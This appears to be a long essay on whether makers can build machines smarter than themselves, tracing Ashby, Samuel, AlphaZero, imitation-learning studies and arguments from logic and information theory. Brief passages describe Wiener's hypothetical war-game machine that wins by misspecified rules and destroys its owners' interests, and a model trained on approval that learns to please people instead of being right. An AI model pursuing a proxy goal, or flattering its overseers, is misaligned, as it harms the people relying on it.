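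Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the centre. A bystander could reset the connections in any way, and if the needles then drifted off, the machine switched its internal settings until they came back. It had about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He had not worked out beforehand which combination would correct which disturbance. The Homeostat therefore found solutions that he had never chosen, though it was not cleverer than he was, and with enough patience he could presumably have found a solution himself.

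The proof depends on the system eventually settling, which it may never do. Ashby believed that isolated systems of the kind he studied always move towards equilibrium. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, by an admirer of his work, calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states without settling. A designer therefore has to check that a particular search makes progress.

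The test matters as much as the search. Ashby hoped that his amplifier would solve social problems, and his example was finding an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people out of work, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. The machine would accept any arrangement that met these three conditions, including a police state. The designers don't need to know the solution, but they need to know what they want well enough to write it down.

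### Bigelow's objection and the results of play

At one of the Macy conferences in 1952, where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists worked out the ideas of cybernetics, Ashby defended the possibility of a chess machine that outplays its designer. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener, objected to the scheme's use of randomness. He argued that random noise adds no information and that trying possibilities at random is no better than going through them systematically.

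Bigelow was right on both points. A noisy vacuum tube contains no knowledge of chess. If nobody knows anything about where the good moves lie, a random order of trials is on average no better than a fixed one, and it is worse if it repeats trials. Turing's own example shows this. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and the only answer is 81. Someone who counts up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, while someone who guesses at random without keeping a record needs 149 tries on average. Turing recommended random search for other reasons. When there are many acceptable answers, a systematic search may spend a long time in a stretch that contains none, and a random search does not need to keep track of what it has tried.

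The new information comes from the results of play. Suppose that a machine varies its way of playing, plays a game with each variation and keeps the ones that win. Each result reveals a little about how good a variation is, which nobody knew before the game. A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Ten thousand games carry at most about 15,850 bits. The designer doesn't have to know any of this information, and the limit is the same whether the variations are random or come from a systematic list.

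A game gives the full 1.58 bits only when all three results are equally likely. A beginner who loses 99% of games, and splits the rest between wins and draws, gets about 0.09 bits a game, or only about 900 bits from ten thousand games. A machine that learns from results alone therefore learns most from opponents about as good as itself, and needs better ones as it improves.

Some of the machine's information may have come from its opponents, if they are strong players. But the machine keeps variations because they beat the opponent, so nothing in the procedure limits it to the opponent's level. Nor did the designer already have this information just by knowing the rules of chess. The rules settle which variations are good, but as Turing pointed out, it is a mistake to suppose that whoever knows the rules knows everything that follows from them.

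Ashby's paper on the chess machine appeared in the same year. *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of his writings edited by Conant (1981), includes the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. An introduction to that chapter concludes that the true designer of a machine like the chess machine is its human designer together with the environment that sends it information. As with Descartes's total cause, a limit on the two together is not a limit on the human designer alone.

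### The cost of searching

A method certain to find the answer is useless if it takes longer than the age of the universe. Ashby thought this the most serious objection to his amplifier and spent half his paper on it. If a solution has a thousand components and each can take a hundred values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A machine that tried one a second would need about 10¹⁹⁹³ years to try them all, and one that tried a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years.

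If the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. Real problems usually lie in between, and Ashby listed several things that shorten the search. A searcher can use a model in place of the real thing. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune this way in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Past experience can show that solutions tend to lie close together. And in many natural problems a small change in the design makes only a small change in the result, so a searcher can improve a design step by step instead of trying everything. Aircraft designers rely on this, and Ashby thought evolution would have been far slower without it.

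He considered chess unrepresentative for the same reason, since moving a rook by one square can turn a good position into a lost one. But his estimate of the size of the game was badly wrong. He imagined ten pieces a side with six moves each, and calculated that a machine checking a million positions a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. He had counted as if all ten pieces moved at every turn, but a player moves only one. That gives about sixty choices at each of the four turns, or 13 million sequences, which the machine could check in thirteen seconds.

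Ashby also calculated the minimum time a search could take. The most efficient test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. For his thousand components, the minimum is about 6,644 yes-or-no answers. Ten thousand evenly balanced games could in principle supply more than twice that much information. No actual series of games would divide the possibilities so evenly, so the calculation shows only that a lack of information does not make the task impossible. Whether a search is practical depends on how much structure the problem has and how much the searcher knows about it. Ashby left this question open and claimed only that the method might work.

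### Evolution as a maker without a mind

Evolution works by the same three steps. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply variation, survival and reproduction are the test, and heredity retains what passes. Ashby said that he could as easily have based his paper on Darwin as on the steam engine. Turing also compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

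Kelly calls evolution's production of human minds "up-creation". He writes in The Technium that "the single yes/no of death" governs natural selection. He sees only two explanations for the extra intelligence, and neither satisfies him. Either it came from nothing, or it was in the universe from the start, as believers in Intelligent Design and many mystics hold.

Another explanation is that an animal's survival or death is a test result, which carries information about its surroundings as a lost game carries information about chess. An animal with slightly better eyesight escapes a predator that catches its neighbour, and the next generation has more genes for good eyesight. Each survival or death carries at most one bit, but evolution has had enormous populations and about four billion years. The genes of living animals have built up a record of what worked, without any mind having to know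 it first. This explains how a process without intelligence could produce minds, though not why the universe allows such complicated organisms to exist.

If a creator is anything that brings something about, evolution refutes the creator limit. A defender will want to define a creator more narrowly, as a mind that intends to make something, which excludes natural selection. This definition is reasonable and avoids the counterexample, but the defender then has to explain why having a mind would be a disadvantage. Human engineers can vary designs, test them and keep the ones that work, as evolution does, and they can also think. Turing expected them to be faster for this reason. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can work out a change that would cure it, while mutations occur whether or not they help.

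The Intelligent Design answer also fails to defend the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself. An intelligence that guided evolution would, like Descartes's God, also be behind human engineers, and could shape their machines through them.

Evolution gives less support to the idea that people will succeed soon. It took billions of years and an immense number of deaths, a scale engineers can't match. It also doesn't favour intelligence itself. It retains whatever reproduces, and bacteria have reproduced very well without brains. Intelligence appeared in nature because it happened to help some animals survive. Engineers who wanted to produce it through a similar process would have to design a test for it.

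### Whether a maker needs a minimum of ability

None of this rules out Kelly's suspicion that a mind must reach some threshold before it can design a better one. Evolution produced minds, but the frog in his example can't run evolution, because it can't set up a test, record the results or choose what to try next. People can do these things, and Kelly's question is whether they can do them well enough to design a mind better than their own.

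John von Neumann had considered a threshold of this kind for machines. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, he notes that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another needs a complete description of the product as well as rules for building it. This gives the strong impression that complication is "degenerative", meaning that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes. Living organisms show the opposite, since their descendants have become more complicated over time.

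He resolved the conflict in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir of floating machine parts of about a dozen kinds. One machine, A, takes a set of instructions and builds whatever they describe. Another, B, copies any instructions without acting on them. A controller, C, has A build the machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C together, the result is another complete machine that can repeat the process.

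Von Neumann's instructions describe only A, B and C. The machine follows them once as a plan and then copies them as a string of parts, so they don't have to describe themselves. This avoids an infinite regress, because a machine that contained a full description of itself would also have to contain a description of that description, and so on.

A does not have to be as complicated as what it builds. Von Neumann says a fixed machine can make something larger and more complex than itself because the instructions will be larger too. This is Ashby's point about the directory in another form. Better instructions still have to come from somewhere, and von Neumann's answer was mutation. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing. But the instructions can also describe an extra device, F, which the machine builds along with its offspring. A change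 to that part of the instructions alters F without stopping reproduction, and later copies inherit it. *From Idea to Reality* reports that he required this ability to pass on mutations because crystals also reproduce, in a sense, but never become more complex. He wanted to understand how machines could become complicated enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems.

He concluded that below some minimum level of complexity, machines can probably build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, they can reproduce themselves or even "construct higher entities". The creator limit would then apply only to makers below that level. That would explain why it sounds plausible, since nearly everything people have built, from machine tools to clockwork, is below it.

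Von Neumann's threshold does not settle Kelly's question, because it concerns the complexity a machine needs to build and copy. A bacterium has passed it, but nobody would expect a bacterium to design a mind. Kelly's threshold concerns the intelligence needed to design intelligence, and there is no proof of where it lies or even that it exists. Turing came closer to this threshold with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a small atomic pile, each neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, and that a few are supercritical and produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he described this passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim it was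 an argument.

People may be better placed than the comparison with frogs and chimpanzees suggests. Unlike frogs, they write down their discoveries, so the maker is a community whose knowledge has grown for centuries although its brains have hardly changed. Kelly himself speaks of the human mind "collectively". Variation and testing also takes less skill than designing a mind from first principles, because the maker only has to recognise an improvement, which is often easier than producing one. For example, checking a proof takes less talent than finding it, and a mediocre chess player can see who has won a game.

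The threshold for building something smarter may nevertheless depend on whether people can recognize a better answer. The result of a chess game is clear, but people have no comparable test for a better economic policy or a deeper philosophical argument, and they may be unable to tell a superior answer from a persuasive bad one. A machine that learned only from their approval would learn to produce answers they like, whether or not those answers are good. It could still become far better than its makers in subjects where results can be checked, such as whether a bridge stands or a prediction comes true. So people might be above the threshold in engineering but below it in other subjects.

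People can show that they can build a mind greater than their own only by building one. A proof that some maker could do it would not be enough. The machine would have to do better than its makers across the range of their intellectual work, including designing such machines, and on problems whose answers nobody had given it. The judges would have to set the tests beforehand, allow for the machine's speed and be able to check the results. Superiority in a single subject would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the procedure can produce a machine better than its makers only in subjects that have a good test.

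## Machines and models that outperformed their makers

Ashby had only argued that a machine could outplay its designer at a board game, but Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that did. He worked on checkers in his spare time and demonstrated a learning version of his program on television in February 1956. Samuel (1959) claimed in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in only 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

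Samuel's checkers program and its successors in backgammon and chess are still a good test of the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself, because a game has a clear result and we can list what the programmer supplied. Over sixty years, programmers came to supply much less.

### From checkers to chess

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming that the opponent would also play well. It could not follow every line to the end, which Samuel estimated would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. The quality of its play therefore depended on the scoring formula, a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre.

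Samuel supplied the rules, the aim of winning more pieces than the opponent, and a list of 38 further features. He thought the features were relevant to good play, but he did not know how much weight each deserved, or even which were good and which were bad. The program used 16 at a time, kept the other 22 in reserve and worked out the weights itself. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with a new score obtained by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the program's favour. The program could use the new score to correct the earlier one because a crude score becomes more reliable when the program looks further ahead.

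For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game and Beta did not. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. After Alpha had done badly in about three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it to try a different combination of weights.

Samuel called the program's play "extremely poor" in the first seven games of an initial series of 28. By the last seven, people were describing it as a better-than-average player, though it still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Wiener reported in *God and Golem, Inc* that after a day or so of learning, the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel said he had been no expert to begin with, and with some more instruction and practice he was able to beat it again.

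This was a modest victory, but it differs from a calculator's because Samuel did not know the weights the program used to beat him. He had also refused to give it standard openings or other human advice. Someone who believes that no creator can make something smarter than itself could reply that Samuel supplied the real insight when he listed the features, and he admitted that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

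Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, removed most of this help in the early 1990s with his backgammon program, TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a description of the board into an estimate of who will win. The network played both sides, and after each move it changed its numbers so that its previous estimate moved closer to the new one. If White's estimated chance of winning rose from 50% to 60%, the difference counted as an error in the earlier estimate. At the end of the game, the actual result took the place of the new estimate. Samuel had used much the same idea, but Tesauro's network could form its own features.

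The first version received only the positions of the pieces and the rules, and it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from moves that a human expert had rated. For later versions, Tesauro added features from Neurogammon and a short search. One of these played 1.5 million games against itself and then lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Expert players changed how they played some opening rolls after studying the program's choices.

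DeepMind built AlphaZero in 2017 without giving it human games to learn from or hand-made features. David Silver and colleagues (2018) reported the main results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. The neural network started with random parameters. For each position, it suggested promising moves, a search tried them out, and the network then learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the game's final result. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so the network could learn from a slightly better player, and the search improved as the network did.

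AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing some 44 million games of chess. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine far stronger than any person, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so raw speed does not explain the win. Many programmers had worked on Stockfish for years. AlphaZero therefore played better than its makers, the best human players and a program built on a good part of what people had collectively learned about chess.

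"Only the rules" needs some qualification, because DeepMind's engineers also chose the network's design and the search method, and paid for an enormous amount of computing. All of this belongs to AlphaZero's total cause, in Descartes's phrase. But the machine ended up with skill at chess, which was not among the things the engineers supplied.

### The dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Samuel's checkers program started an argument about what it showed. Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and rejected the popular belief that a machine cannot be original because it only puts out what people put in. He offered Samuel's program as evidence. It could beat Samuel, he wrote, and people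 who had played it found both its tactics and its strategy original.

Wiener's main concern was control. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. But a machine works much faster than people can think, so its operators may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and then decides when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win by those rules and destroy everything its owners cared about. He concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

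The warning reached a public already uneasy about automation. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that U.S. manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. He treats Wiener's article as a sign of a new way of thinking about people and machines.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He did not change his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on an early paper of Wiener's and calls Wiener's later attitude to automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

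Samuel and Wiener were mostly arguing about different things, and a detail in Samuel's 1959 paper shows how they could both be right. Samuel had fixed in advance that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He wrote that if he had reversed this preference, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. The program became more skilled through play, but it could not change the goal Samuel had given it. His reply to Wiener is therefore correct about goals in a program of this kind. If it also means that a program's skill cannot exceed its programmer's, it is wrong, because Samuel's own program had beaten him.

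Wiener made a similar distinction in *God & Golem, Inc.* He accepted that in one sense the designer builds in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits. Wiener pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating his machine.

This also answers Wiener's question about whether a creator can play a significant game with his own creature. The game is not significant if the creator foresees every move. Wiener thought the contest between God and the Devil could be real only if God is less than omnipotent and might lose. Human creators meet that condition because, as Turing pointed out, they do not foresee everything that follows from the rules they write.

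Like Ashby, Wiener saw that this kind of learning needs a clear test of success. He compared tasks without one to the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Success has no meaning in such a game, so no one can learn a policy for achieving it.

### Models that imitate people

AlphaZero and its predecessors could play better than people because they learned from the results of games. Developers first train a language model, by contrast, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly should write as people do, including their mistakes, so the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself looks much more plausible here.

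In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data included the results of the games, but no boards, list of rules or labels showing which players were good. The researchers then tested each model in 300 games against Stockfish at three of Stockfish's weaker settings.

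The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the first model about 500 points above the best player it had learned from, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 95% under the usual rating formula. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed the ratings of the players it had learned from.

The two successful models beat their teachers only at low temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its moves. For any position, the model assigns a probability to each possible move. At a temperature of 1, it plays a move with a 10% probability one time in ten. At a temperature close to 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

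Zhang and colleagues proved that the creator limit holds in a simplified setting, where a machine perfectly imitates a group of experts. Suppose that *k* experts contribute equally to the training data, that each is equally likely to answer every question, and that their average results are R₁, R₂, … Rₖ. The machine gives each move the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Its own average result is then (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/*k*, which cannot be greater than the best expert's average result.

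Lowering the temperature makes the imitator choose the most common answer, as in a majority vote. A simpler case shows why that helps. Three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. With five such judges, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

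Weak chess players can play reasonably for most of a game and then make a terrible move. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes and the sensible move gets many. The researchers found evidence for this in the games of the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature raised its average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to only about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, which probably decided the games.

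The voting is partly a metaphor. After about fifteen moves, most games reach positions that have never occurred before, so there are no earlier votes to count, and the model has to estimate what a crowd of players would do. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of a game reflected which side was winning, which may be how it makes these estimates.

### When the crowd does not help

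If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any one of them. If the judges instead always make the same mistakes, asking three is no better than asking one. And if all judges share a misconception that makes them wrong on 30% of the questions, adding judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 70%.

Shared mistakes may explain why the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Better players make fewer careless mistakes, and more of their remaining mistakes come from things none of them understands. To check this, the researchers measured how much players' moves differed in common positions. Moves varied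 most in the weakest group and least in the group that included players rated up to 1500. The researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly in the opening and the endgame, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Voting also cannot produce an excellent move that hardly anyone would consider. Zhang and colleagues say their experiment gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability, and they describe what they observed as "just denoising of errors".

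Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways an imitator can do better than the people it imitates. They created a world of fictional people and places, with simulated experts who each knew some of the facts about it and were wrong about the rest. The experts wrote short paragraphs, and a small language model learned from them. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Each question had many possible wrong answers, so the experts' errors were scattered among them and the correct answer was still the most common. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among experts who are usually wrong would tend to give the wrong answer.

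Real people often share their errors, so Abreu and colleagues also studied a case that does not need a vote. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about codes, while a cryptographer does the reverse, so each scores 60% over both subjects. If they write equally often about everything, the average text on law is also right 60% of the time. But if the lawyer writes nine-tenths of the text about law, that text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84% of the time, and the same holds for the cryptographer and codes. A model that copies the text on each subject will score 84%, well above either of them. This works only if people write more about what they know, which is plausible for technical subjects and less so for subjects on which everyone has an opinion.

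A model can also combine facts that no one person has put together. One expert may know who someone works for, and another may know where that employer has its head office, but neither can say which city that person's employer is based in. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can answer if it learns the separate facts in a form that lets it chain them, and if chaining is simpler for it than memorising every answer. This goes beyond removing errors, because the model gives a correct answer that none of its sources could have given.

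In all these cases, the model outperforms each person it learned from, but that doesn't mean it outperforms all of them working together. The weak chess players could have voted on every move, and the lawyer and the cryptographer could have passed questions to each other. A well-organised group could have done what the model does, but it would have taken more effort, and people rarely organise themselves that well.

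### Weak teachers and strong pupils

A related problem arises if machines become more capable than the people who train them, because people would then have to correct machines whose best answers they could not reliably judge. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having a weak model teach a strong one. They had a model at the level of GPT-2 (released in 2019) label examples of various language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, many of which were wrong.

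GPT-4 consistently did better than its weak teacher, so it was not merely copying the teacher's labels. The researchers measured the improvement by comparing it with GPT-4 trained on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher scores 60% and GPT-4 scores 90% with correct labels but 75% with the teacher's labels, GPT-4 has recovered half of the gap. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over its teacher's, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on these tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

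The experiment does not show that GPT-2 created something more intelligent than itself, because GPT-4 had already acquired its abilities from a vast amount of text. GPT-2's labels mainly indicated which of those abilities to use, much as a choirmaster can improve a singer whose voice is far better than his own. The experiment is relevant to the worry that people could not train a machine whose answers they can't fully judge. It suggests that partly wrong guidance can be enough, provided that the ability comes from elsewhere and the errors follow no pattern that the model could learn and repeat.

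### From single tasks to general ability

The claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself is false for single tasks. Samuel's checkers program played better than Samuel for a time, and AlphaZero played better than any human. The designers did not know the weights or the moves, so these machines were not just doing quickly what their designers already knew how to do. The chess models also show that even a machine that learns by imitating people can play better than each of them.

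None of these machines was smarter overall than its maker. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for chess, shogi and Go, and the network that played chess could not play Go or write a program like AlphaZero. The singularity argument depends on machines having more general ability.

Language models are a better test of this, because one model can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence. Hardly any individual could do that, so such a system already has broader competence than the people who built it, though its answers on law might still be worse than a good lawyer's.

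*Humanity's Last Exam*, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 2,500 difficult questions from nearly a thousand contributors, on subjects from classics to rocket engineering. No contributor could answer more than a fraction of the questions, so a system with a high score would know more than any single contributor. But some contributor already knew the answer to each question, so even a perfect score would not show whether the system could do anything that the contributors could not do together.

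The answer key sets another limit. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the exam's chemistry and biology questions. A system that knew more than the examiners would lose marks on those questions.

A correct proof of something that nobody had been able to prove is better evidence, because no contributor knew the answer beforehand. It is also easier to check than most kinds of original work. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so people need to confirm only that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. An informal proof needs expert readers, who may take months and can miss errors.

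## Mathematical limits on what a program can produce

Some defenders of the creator limit accept that machines have beaten people at games, and argue from mathematics instead. Theorems in information theory and logic do limit what any program can produce, and examples of impressive machines cannot refute them. But a theorem applies only to what it defines, such as the amount of information in a message, the length of a description or the set of statements a system can prove. To support the creator limit, a defender also has to connect what the theorem defines with intelligence.

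### Information about a source

Suppose W is a fact about the world, X is an observation of it, and Y is anything computed from X without looking at W again. The data-processing inequality states that I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W), where I is the average number of bits of information that one thing provides about another. Processing an observation therefore cannot add information about its source.

For example, if a friend tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a line that randomly reverses one message in ten, the message carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and no program can extract more from it. If the friend reports the same toss again and the line makes its errors independently, the two messages together carry about 0.74 bits. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the second message is a new observation.

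A defender of the claim can apply the inequality to AI by letting W be the world, X everything that people have written, and Y a model trained on X. If the model learns from nothing else, it cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. But that text contains far more than any of the model's makers knows. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) also points out that the inequality applies only to a closed process, and that a process is open if it includes an experiment, a simulator or a checker whose results depend on the facts in question. Random numbers generated inside the machine do not make a process open, which agrees with Bigelow's objection to Ashby.

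Even in a closed process, the inequality does not limit intelligence. A human brain also cannot add information about the world to its observations by processing them. The recorded positions of Uranus already contained information about where Neptune was, and Le Verrier's calculations added none, but nobody knew where to point a telescope until someone had done the calculations. Much of what people call intelligence consists of drawing useful conclusions from information they already have.

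### Short programs and hard problems

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

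If a program *f* runs on an input *x*, the Kolmogorov complexity of its output is at most K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*, where *c* is a fixed constant. Ignoring the constant, a 1,000-bit program with no input cannot print a string with a complexity of 10,000 bits. This is a real limit on programs, and it resembles a version of Descartes's principle measured in bits. But complexity is a poor measure of ability. A file of a billion coin tosses cannot do anything, yet it is far more complex than a short program that plays good chess.

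Chess also shows that a short program can take an impractically long time to run. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, because a short program could in principle find it by working backwards from every possible ending. Perfect play therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity. But chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than a billion billion years to get through them all. Someone who has only the rules may still play badly, even though the rules completely describe perfect play.

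Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to both theories' assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because a short program and the rules of chess were enough to produce its network. Yet the network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. For anyone with limited computing power, having the program is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

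Ciphers depend on the same difference. A good pseudorandom generator turns, say, 256 secret bits into a million bits. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible secret and find only 256 bits of information in the output. But if the generator is as good as cryptographers believe, nobody with a real computer could tell the output from a million coin tosses.

Random-looking digits are not knowledge, so Finzi and colleagues also define epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with a fixed amount of computing power can learn. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 steps of a simple rule. The rule set each cell's next state based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under one rule the pattern was periodic, and the model learned it almost at once. Under another the model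 made no progress, because the result looked random. Under a third the model kept improving as it trained and acquired a great deal of structure. The three programs were about equally short and took equally long to run, so the researchers could not have used program length or running time to tell how much there was to learn from the output.

The same work answers the common argument that a model that perfectly imitates people can only match whatever produced its training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that names the murderer near the end. A model that predicts the name must have inferred the murderer from the clues. The author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards, without solving the mystery.

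Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this. Their program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another, and hid part of the table from the model. The program never had to infer anything because it had the whole table, but the model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence so far. This is a toy problem, and the researchers have not proved their more general claim that there is no limit on how far such learned structure can exceed the length of the program behind the data. They also warn that this structure may not help with a particular task. But the experiment does show that a model can learn a skill that the process behind its data never used.

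### Gödel and the classes of machines

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, cannot prove every truth about numbers. He constructed a sentence, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system proved G, then G would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it does not prove G, and G is true.

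The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are superior to machines. He reasoned that a computer that proves theorems follows a formal system, so it cannot prove that system's Gödel sentence, G, but a person can see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If Lucas and Penrose were right, people could not build a computer with a mathematician's full insight, and the intelligence explosion would not begin.

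The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence G is true, which requires knowing that the system is consistent. That is reasonable for a system in a textbook, but nobody could tell by inspection whether a program with billions of learned numbers is consistent. The system can also prove that if it is consistent, then G is true, so the person's only advantage is a willingness to assume consistency.

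People face the same difficulty. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that does not make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that people state without proof that no such limits apply to the human intellect. Chalmers also thinks Gödelian arguments fail, and he cites his 1995 reply to Penrose, which rejected the assumption that people can know that their own reasoning is sound.

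Gödel's theorem does not support the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself. Anyone can take the Gödel sentence G, which a consistent system cannot prove, and add it to that system's axioms to get a stronger system that proves G. Adding an axiom takes hardly any intelligence, so proving more theorems is not a good measure of intelligence.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord's 2012 argument comes closer to the creator limit because it concerns what machines can build. He sorted machines into classes by the problems they can solve. Class M2 covers everything an ordinary computer could do with unlimited time and memory. A machine in class M3 could also solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

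Turing's work explains why no program in M2 can do this. Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a program will stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Bringsjord argued that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3, and that a series of machines starting with ordinary AI can therefore never reach superintelligence. He also argued that people belong to M3 while AI is confined to M2, so that AI cannot even reach the human level.

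Chalmers replies that intelligence does not depend only on computational class. If people are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence for that class. He also thinks that a machine in M2 might build one in M3, because the theory of computation covers only what a machine does with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can simulate, a machine with the right equipment might assemble a device that uses them.

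Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people belong to M3. If they do, the brain must depend on natural processes that go beyond computation, and engineers might put the same processes into a machine, which would remove the supposed difference between people and the machines they could build. The theorem that ordinary programs cannot solve the halting problem is correct, but a machine could do a century of scientific research in a week without solving it.

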